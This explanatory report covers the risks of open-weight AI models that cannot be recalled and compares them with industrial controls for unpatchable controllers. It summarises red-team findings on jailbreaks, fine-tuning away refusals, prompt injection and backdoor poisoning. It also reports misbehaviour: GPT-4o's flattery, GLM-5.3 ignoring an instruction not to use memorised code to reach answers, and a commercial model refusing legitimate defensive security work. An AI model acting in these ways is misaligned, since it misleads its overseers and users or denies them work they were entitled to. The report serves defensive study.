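# Containing released AI models that cannot be patched or recalled

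## What does it mean that a released model cannot be patched or recalled?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Nobody can undo the publication. If researchers later find a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it has no access to the copies that other people and organisations, the holders, already have. A frozen model is a copy that its developer can no longer change, withdraw or switch off. Containing a frozen model means using safeguards outside the model to limit the harm it can do. These safeguards are in the networks it runs on, the services it can reach and the organisations that use it. Operators of power stations, waterworks and factories have long protected old industrial controllers in a similar way, because those controllers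 often cannot be patched either.

### Weights, downloads and servers

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report on open models that a model learns its weights during training, from many examples and towards an objective set by its developers. A programmer cannot find the number responsible for a bad answer and correct it as they would a faulty line of code. To change the model's behaviour, the developer normally trains it further, which produces a different set of weights, so a "patch" for a model is usually a replacement.

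The files can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. A consumer hard drive can hold that much, but running the model at a useful speed takes data-centre equipment, so many more people can store a copy than can run one. Smaller models need much less. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the most capable models within a year or less, according to its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

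A holder typically downloads the files from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, and loads them into serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, which passes inputs to the model and returns its outputs. The holder may run the model on their own machine or on one rented from a cloud company. After the download, the model runs without any connection to its developer.

With a closed model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send inputs through a web page or an API, which lets one program call another, and receive only the outputs. Some developers offer a model this way and also publish its weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The company can still alter, restrict or shut down the model on its own servers, but it no longer has control over everyone else's copies.

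### Four powers that end with release

The complaint that nobody can patch or recall a released model runs together four separate losses, which matter in different situations.

One power a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to change existing copies. A company that finds its closed model giving dangerous advice can retrain it or adjust the filters around it, and every user gets the altered version with the next request. A developer cannot do this to a file on somebody else's disk. It can change every copy only before release, and some developers now use that time to reduce risks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai said in August 2026 it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says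 it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A developer that cannot repair a released model may still want to withdraw it. Deleting the files from Hugging Face stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. People who have the files can share them by other means, and some developers never relied on a central site. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but they see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Taking a model down therefore mainly affects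 people who have not yet looked for it. A government may be able to order a known holder to delete a copy, but this legal power does not give the developer control over the file.

The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Requests to a closed model go to the developer's own machines, so it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and ban accounts. With open weights, the developer learns of misuse only if somebody reports or publishes it. Casper and colleagues point out that this also hampers research, because nobody can easily study how far a model has spread or what it has done. After a warning about a flaw, nobody has a central record for counting the affected copies or checking whether their holders acted. Outsiders can detect some copies because their holders have accidentally left servers exposed to the internet.

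Finally, no developer can make holders adopt a newer version. In July 2026, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot cut hacking data from the successor, but the published copies of K3 remain unchanged, and a person who wants K3 for hacking has good reason to keep it. Phone and browser makers also have users who put off updates, but they can install updates automatically or stop old versions from connecting to their services. A model's developer can do neither, because a downloaded model runs without the developer's services.

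A hospital that uses a flawed model to summarise records would gladly install a corrected version, but it may struggle to learn that the correction exists and to test it. A fraudster would refuse the correction, so even a perfect repair would have no effect on the fraudster's copy. For that copy, the important losses are the developer's ability to withdraw it and to oversee its use.

### What a holder can still change

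Holders have more power over a released model than its developer does. They can fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, which NTIA notes typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A holder can fine-tune its own copy to suppress a known fault, but the quality of the repair depends on the holder's skill, and the repair stays in that copy unless the holder shares it.

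Open-weight models are seldom open source in the full sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A holder who traces a fault to the training data therefore cannot remove the offending material and retrain the model from scratch, and can only modify the finished model, for example by fine-tuning it. But fine-tuning works equally well for removing safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that people have adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically for that purpose.

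The serving software is easier to maintain because it is an ordinary program. Its makers can issue a security fix, which a holder can install without changing the weights. Such an update can fix a bug that lets an intruder take over the machine, but it does not remove any tendency the model has to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. Holders can also add or replace filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. But anyone with the weights can run the model without those filters, so both kinds of maintenance depend on the holder choosing to do them.

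### Two closed models and one open one

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. After the release, outside evaluation found that the new version flattered and agreed with users too readily and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the control a developer has over a closed model. The rollback needed no new training and no action by users, because OpenAI still had the older weights and decided which version answered each request.

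Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 shows withdrawal on a larger scale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that on Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not require a general shutdown. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the company switched the models off for everyone to ensure that it complied. The company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By late that evening, no customer could use either model. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Engadget's *US government allows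 Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that access would start to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

OpenAI has no comparable power over gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released itself. Casper and colleagues, who compare the model with GPT-4o, put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. One company may download the same files many times, and copies shared by other routes are not counted, but the figure still gives an idea of the scale on which a recall would have to work. If the June order had concerned gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have removed the download page and asked hosting companies to stop offering the model, but every copy on a private machine would have kept running.

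### Why people value open weights

Many holders choose an open model partly because of this permanence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists among the benefits a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue, private hosting that sends no data to the developer, adaptation to particular tasks, and safety research that requires access to the weights. In June, Anthropic's customers had no assurance against change or discontinuation. Open models can also cost less. On security tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI calculated a cost of $6.12 per task for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For some uses, a service on a distant company's servers would be a poor substitute. Mozilla, an advocate of open technology, points to a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models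 for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and to East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal.

### How capable the frozen copies are

The best open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed ones by about three months on general measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a closed model had first reached each open model's score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they keep private, so open models are probably further behind the most advanced systems in existence.

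On individual tests, the difference can almost disappear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But benchmark scores may overstate how capable open models are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks drawn from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Their report appeared on the day Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so it probably reflects earlier open models.

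The general gap has not closed steadily either. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months. In May 2026, it estimated four months for the period since January.

In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months in its tests of models from January to September 2025. It tested models on 70 short security tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated networks that they had to attack in many steps. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated networks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also warned that the estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match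 the large advance that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

GLM-5.3 has since come close to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index against their 162 and 165. The leading closed models now score 171. Mantell and Stewart put the gap at six to seven months and caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so their figure does not mean that open models have fallen further behind since July. By announcement date, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind GPT-5.4, the March model whose score it surpassed.

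AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. For some abilities, that time has already passed. Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

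## Which known flaws stay in released models?

Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 got its flaws along with its hacking ability. Some flaws mainly endanger the holder, who would want to fix them. Others endanger people who have never used the model, and a hostile holder may have chosen the model because of them. How a flaw arises largely determines whom it harms and how much a holder can do about it.

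### Refusals that a holder can remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, called pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. This later training changes how the model tends to respond to such requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a person who suppresses the refusals gets a model that is about as capable as before.

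Security researchers at Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a false cover story, which anyone can type, worked 64% of the time. A technique that needs control over how the model runs worked 92% of the time, and altering the weights worked every time. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

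None of these techniques succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded models. But users of Anthropic's API cannot attempt two of the three, so the comparison mostly reflects who controls the weights rather than whose refusal training is better. Vonk points out that Anthropic also sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3.

CAISI, which has no product to sell, got similar results when it tested the previous model, GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It still refused most of them when the testers added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. Those tasks contained no openly malicious wording, and legitimate security testers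 do the same work. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The testers did not change the model's weights, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. One approach, unlearning, aims to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. Teams that develop such defences often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the same kinds of defence perform much worse when outsiders attack them. Casper and colleagues found that the leading methods had repeatedly failed within dozens of training steps, and that the best result in outside tests was several hundred steps. A step usually processes a batch of examples,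 so step counts and example counts are not directly comparable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has been enough to reverse unlearning.

The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. They may not delay an attacker much either, because even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues note. Anthropic spent more, presumably because GLM-5.3 is far larger than the models researchers usually test defences on. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, but developers can do it only before release.

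The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns AI-generated images. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. There is less public evidence of harm from hacking. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is a fair point against the more alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and attackers rarely disclose which model they used.

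A careful holder can strengthen the refusals in its own copy, but this doesn't protect people from a hostile holder. Some careful holders also don't want more refusals, because a refusal can itself be a flaw. In July 2026, a commercial model refused to help Hugging Face respond to an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

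### Instructions from strangers

In a jailbreak, the model's own user tries to get around its safeguards, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document that someone else's model will read. A language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. The result may only be a bad summary, but if the model is an agent, connected to tools so that its output causes actions, a hidden sentence can lead it to forward or delete private files.

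The US government has tested open models for this weakness since at least 2025. That September, NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, announced an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and listed security among their shortcomings. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has newer results and a more detailed design. CAISI's later assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 focused on hacking ability.

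For the July tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an office assistant with access to invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers tried to make it carry out four malicious tasks by hiding instructions in each of these three types of material, which gave twelve combinations. For each combination, they tried 31 published attacks in a preliminary round, chose the most effective one and used it in new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

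In a harder test, CAISI used an automated system to write new attacks and search for ones that worked on each model. It ran the search five times, with one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open models, but fewer than the American closed models. Some of the difference from the closed models may come from their companies' additional filters, which were switched on, whereas CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A holder choosing between a hosted service and a download without such filters would face the same difference.

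GLM-5.2's perfect record against published attacks helps holders, because many attackers copy what they find online, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who is willing to experiment. Bengio and colleagues, who use "prompt injection" broadly for inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, report that such attacks succeed about half the time when the attacker has ten tries. Their figure comes from developers' own tests of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell over that period. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate over ten tries would mean about 7% per try and about 97% over fifty tries. This calculation leaves out what real attackers learn from their failures.

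Attackers can easily get those extra tries against a frozen model, because they can download the same weights and practise in private for as long as they like. An attack that works on their copy has a good chance of working on the target. Against a closed model, they have to send their attempts to the developer, who may notice and respond. OpenAI stated in *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) that CAISI had found two weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent, which together allowed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But hosting a model doesn't guarantee that a repair will work. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK institute, AISI, found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request it tried with GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated its safeguards,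 but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

Prompt injection harms the holder, its customers and anyone whose data the agent can reach, so an honest holder wants it fixed. The holder can switch to a model that resists injection better or fine-tune its copy against known attacks. Neither step rules out new attacks, so the holder also has to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Jailbreaks matter to an honest holder if it offers the model to the public, for example as a chatbot on a shop's website. A criminal with a private copy has less use for jailbreaks because he can remove the model's refusals altogether.

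### Behaviour that someone planted

A model can also contain behaviour that somebody planted without its holder's knowledge. The usual form is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then makes it do what the attacker intended. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs unless a user's files mention a certain company.

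An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by publishing poisoned documents that a developer later collects as training data. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents can be enough, regardless of the model's size. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), so 250 documents are a tiny share of the data and easy to miss. The number comes from research, not from a known attack on a released model.

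Open-weight models offer further opportunities to introduce harmful behaviour because several people often handle them. After the developer publishes the weights, one person may fine-tune them for medical questions, another may compress the result to fit a smaller computer, and a third may download that version without looking into its history. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these people could introduce a harmful behaviour, and that involving so many people makes it harder to establish who was responsible. They also note that Hugging Face hosts so many models that it can struggle to identify those that break its rules.

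Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding a backdoor, because a model with one can still answer normal questions as well as ever. Before its main tests, CAISI checked that its compressed version of GLM-5.2 reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test. This check is a sensible way to catch a damaged file or a wrong setting, but a model with a backdoor could easily pass it. The tester would have to hit on the trigger, and there are too many possibilities to try. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers of only three tokens, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30,000 years. Testers can do better than blind search, for instance by concentrating on plausible triggers, but failing to find a backdoor remains weak evidence that none exists.

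David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (reported in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Backdoors are even harder to rule out than other flaws, because someone has designed them to escape notice.

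A holder's options depend on where the behaviour entered. If a third party added it, the holder can go back to the original developer's files, but those files also contain the behaviour if it came from the original training data. Fine-tuning might weaken it, but ordinary examples never trigger the response, so training on them is unlikely to change it much. Without the trigger, the holder also cannot check whether the repair worked. The victims are the holder and the people who rely on its model, so almost every holder would want a repair. The exception is a dishonest supplier who planted the behaviour and offers the model to others.

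### New abilities from old weights

A developer's tests before release show what a model can do with the methods available at that time. The published weights stay the same, but other people may later find methods that let the model do more.

Training in step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case. Earlier language models tended to answer questions directly. Developers found that a model solves harder problems if it first writes out a long series of intermediate steps, and that it can learn to do so from worked examples. The older model already has much of the necessary knowledge, so this training can take little time and money. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples, combined with repeated reasoning, can lift a model significantly above its advertised capabilities. They call such unused potential a "capability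 overhang" and consider it poorly understood for open models. Someone with a copy could apply the method to a model that its developer had released years earlier because it seemed too weak to be dangerous.

Z.ai's models show how quickly the hacking ability of open models can grow. The company announced GLM-5.3 two months after it released GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. Vonk reports that CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1%, but this score counts the best of three attempts at each task, so the two may not be strictly comparable. However, Japan's AI safety institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*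 (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, which required the model to take full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.2 solved none of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved four.

These scores are only indirect evidence of what further training can add to old weights, because GLM-5.3 may differ from GLM-5.2 in other ways. Z.ai also has far more money, data and expertise than a lone criminal. But a well-funded group could have begun training the published GLM-5.2 weights for hacking in June, and it would have had no reason to tell anyone.

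Giving a model new tools can have a similar effect without any training. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who had trained a model without material on biological threats. The model could still answer questions about those threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or paper that contained the answers. When Casper and colleagues wrote, no one had tried the harder test with large models, a complex real-world task in which the model has to find the right sources itself. Human experts search more effectively than novices, so missing knowledge may still slow a model down. But a developer who removes knowledge from a model cannot assume that the model will never use it.

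Because of these possibilities, a developer's tests before release should include an attempt to make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it, as a hostile holder might. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. If a developer repeats the tests after release because a new method has appeared, the results come too late to affect the copies people already have.

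A cheap way to make an old model reason better would put potential victims of misuse at risk. Most holders, such as hospitals and software companies, would welcome the improvement and have nothing to repair, but a hostile holder would actively look for it.

### Sycophancy, errors and outdated knowledge

Many faults involve no attacker. A model may confidently state falsehoods, ignore part of an instruction or agree with whatever its user believes. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. If the model's weights had been open, the flattery would have stayed in each copy until its holder fixed or replaced that copy.

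GLM-5.3 has a fault of this type that could mislead a company deciding whether to use it. The security company Irregular tested whether the model could find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. The test rules did not forbid this, and closed models have done the same. But a company that relied on the results might overestimate how well the model would check private code it had never seen. Cutting off internet access would not stop the model from using memorised code, because that code is in the weights.

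Irregular then ran separate tests in which it explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. A tester who checked only the answers would have missed the violations. Pogorelec reports Irregular's advice that organisations test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it broader access or more autonomy. This matters particularly for agents, which are often told to leave certain systems alone.

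A released model's knowledge also goes out of date, because the model was trained on material collected before a cutoff date. If regulators withdraw a medicine the following year, a frozen copy may still recommend it as confidently as before. Holders can often deal with this without changing the weights, by giving the model current documents along with each question. This works because a model can use information that was not in its training data, which is also how O'Brien's model was able to answer questions about biological threats.

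Fine-tuning can correct other faults, such as using the wrong format or agreeing too readily with the user. But it can have side effects well outside the subject of the training. Casper and colleagues report that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a relatively safe model. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write better summaries should therefore test the summaries and also retest the model's refusals and its resistance to hidden instructions.

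Holders have good reason to fix most of these defects, because much of the harm falls on them as bad work and complaints. They may still decide a repair costs too much, especially if the errors hurt patients or job applicants rather than paying customers. Some may even earn more by leaving sycophancy unfixed, since flattery can keep people coming back to a companionship app.

### Who wants the repair

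A safeguard that the holder installs, such as a filter or a restriction on an agent's tools, works only as long as the holder wants it to. If the flaw harms the holder, the main obstacles are a lack of knowledge, skill and money, and good advice or better tools can help. If the holder benefits from the flaw, protection has to come from the company that rents out the computers, the likely target or the state. Readers can therefore use the last column of the table to judge which safeguards could work.

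| Flaw | Who is harmed | Does the holder want it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Removable refusals | Victims of hacking, fraud or abuse, usually strangers to the holder | A hostile holder does not. A careful one often does, but may want fewer refusals for security work |
| Prompt injection | The holder, its customers and anyone whose data the agent can reach | Yes |
| Jailbreaks by users of a holder's service | The holder, and people whom those users go on to harm | Yes, if the holder runs an honest service |
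| Planted behaviour | The holder and people who rely on its model | Yes, but it may not know the behaviour exists. A supplier who planted it does not |
| Abilities that emerge after release | Potential victims of misuse | Rarely. Careful holders welcome better performance, and hostile ones look for it |
| Errors, broken instructions and outdated knowledge | The holder, its customers and people affected by its decisions | Usually, if the repair is affordable |
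| Sycophancy | The model's users | Sometimes. An operator that profits from flattery may prefer to keep it |

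## How do industrial operators protect controllers that cannot be patched?

A water company with a flawed pump controller is in much the same position as a careful holder of a flawed AI model. The company would repair the controller, but often no fix exists, or the pump cannot be stopped for long enough to install one. Engineers therefore block most of the routes to the controller and monitor the few that remain.

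Industrial controllers are part of operational technology (OT), which *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a short program and switches motors or valves accordingly, many times a second.

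### Why controllers go unpatched

Owners often keep a PLC for as long as the machinery it drives, which can be decades. Updating it usually means stopping the process, and a faulty update could leave a town without water, so owners wait for a planned shutdown. By then the manufacturer may have discontinued the product or gone out of business. Some owners choose not to install an available update. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for this.

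The protocols that industrial devices use to communicate also have weaknesses. Modbus, which dates from 1979, cannot check who sent a command, so a controller using it will carry out any properly formed instruction from any machine that can reach it. A secure version exists, but it works only if the equipment at both ends supports it.

A design decision can make a flaw impossible to patch, as it did in Logix controllers from the manufacturer Rockwell Automation. Engineers program these controllers with Rockwell's own software, which uses a secret key to prove to the controller that it is genuine. Three groups of researchers independently found that an outsider could discover the key. Anyone who has it and can reach a controller over the network can pass for the genuine software and change the controller's program. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) gives the flaw the maximum severity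 score of 10 and states that it "cannot be mitigated with a patch".

Rockwell recommends other protections instead. Many of the controllers have a physical switch with a "Run" position that blocks remote changes to the program. Some newer models support CIP Security, a protocol extension that authenticates connections with certificates or keys the owner manages. Since May 2021, owners of certain models without this feature have been able to put a separate proxy device in front of the controller. For some other models, the switch is the only product-specific measure Rockwell lists, and for one, SoftLogix 5800, it offers only general advice on network design. Attackers' use of the flaw became public in March 2026, five years after the flaw was disclosed, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*.

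Some controllers cannot be patched because the flaw is in the hardware. Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* describes how an attacker could bypass these PLCs' start-up software checks and install altered software that stays in place. Siemens plans no fix for the affected devices. It has released new hardware versions without the flaw and advises owners of the old ones to restrict physical access, for example with locked cabinets. Locks protect well against this flaw because the attacker has to touch the device, but they would do little against the Rockwell flaw, which can be exploited from anywhere with a network route to the controller.

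### Compensating controls

The Run switch, the proxy and the locked cabinet are what NIST calls compensating controls, which are safeguards that an organisation uses in place of its standard ones to provide equivalent or comparable protection. For example, many PLCs cannot require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, recommends placing a gateway in front of the PLC to require it instead.

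The "equivalent or comparable" standard is demanding because the gateway protects only the route that passes through it. A technician who plugs an infected laptop directly into the PLC bypasses it. An owner therefore has to know every route to the controller before claiming that a compensating control makes up for the missing protection.

### From an inventory to a security level

Many operators organise this work with IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial automation. The owner first decides which installation to assess and lists its devices and connections. This can take a lot of investigation, because old plants accumulate undocumented equipment. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link that does not appear on any network diagram but gives outsiders a way in.

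The owner then does an initial risk assessment to identify the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled each part of the installation. Losing the billing system would be expensive, but losing control of chlorine dosing could poison people. The owner uses this assessment to divide the installation into zones. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, by ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, defines a zone as a group of assets with the same security requirements. Owners usually start by separating office computers from control equipment, safety systems from ordinary controls, and permanent equipment from wireless devices and visitors' laptops.

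Zones communicate through conduits, which consist of assets used only for communication. A conduit may be a single serial cable or a whole network with its switches and firewalls. These devices have their own security requirements, since an intruder who takes over a firewall can open the zones behind it. A zone can contain smaller zones and use several conduits. ISAGCA notes that one PLC can easily connect to ten or more conduits, and the owner has to control each of these routes. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) argues that conduits in particular need more detailed guidance, and provides a flow chart for connecting zones with different security levels.

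The first division is provisional. The owner then carries out a detailed assessment, working through possible attacks on each zone and conduit, revising the boundaries and deciding how much protection each one needs. IEC 62443 expresses the required protection as a security level from 1 to 4, according to the kind of attacker the zone should withstand.

| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
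|---|---|
| 1 | Mistakes and accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources and general computer skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks by highly motivated people with extensive resources and knowledge of industrial systems |

The standards apply this scale in three ways. The target level is the protection the risk assessment requires. The capability level is what a device or system can provide by itself when configured correctly. The achieved level is what the zone provides in practice. If a pump zone has a target of 3 and its old PLC has a capability of 1, the owner has to make up the difference with compensating controls or accept the remaining risk. Poor configuration can also lower the achieved level. A router with a capability of 3 adds very little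 protection if it still has its factory password.

A single number can hide weak points, so the standards also rate seven types of protection separately, including user identification, system integrity and restriction of data flows. A firewall can greatly improve how well a zone restricts data flows, but it does not let an old PLC detect that someone has altered its program. The levels describe types of attacker rather than probabilities, so a level 3 rating does not show how often a zone will fail.

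### The main tools

The basic rule for a conduit is default deny, which means a firewall blocks all traffic except listed connections. NCSC considers filtering by address and port the minimum between OT zones. Such a filter can allow only the supervisory server, which collects readings and passes on operators' commands, to contact a PLC. But if readings and commands use the same port, the filter cannot distinguish a request for the water pressure from an order to stop the pump. More advanced firewalls inspect the messages and can allow the request while blocking the order. They have to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, which makes them more attractive targets.

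Outside technicians still sometimes need access. In a flat network, a technician who connects to service one device can reach every other device too. With brokered access, the technician connects to an intermediary computer in a buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, between the plant and the outside world. The intermediary checks who is connecting, records the session and relays it to the one device that needs work. The plant should open the connection only during the job.

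An approved connection can still carry a harmful message. A protocol gateway compares each message with a description of acceptable traffic, such as the permitted commands and the range of each value, and rejects everything else. Unlike a list of known attacks, this "known good" approach can block attacks nobody has seen before, but it lets through harmful commands within the accepted range.

A data diode is hardware that carries data in only one direction. A typical design has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so the plant can send readings to the office but no wrong setting can open a path back. The receiver cannot confirm that the data arrived, which rules out many ordinary protocols. A diode also does not filter the data it carries, so one that points into the plant will let malicious files through. The NCSC warns against installing two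 diodes in opposite directions and joining the flows with software, because this restores the two-way connection that the diode was meant to prevent.

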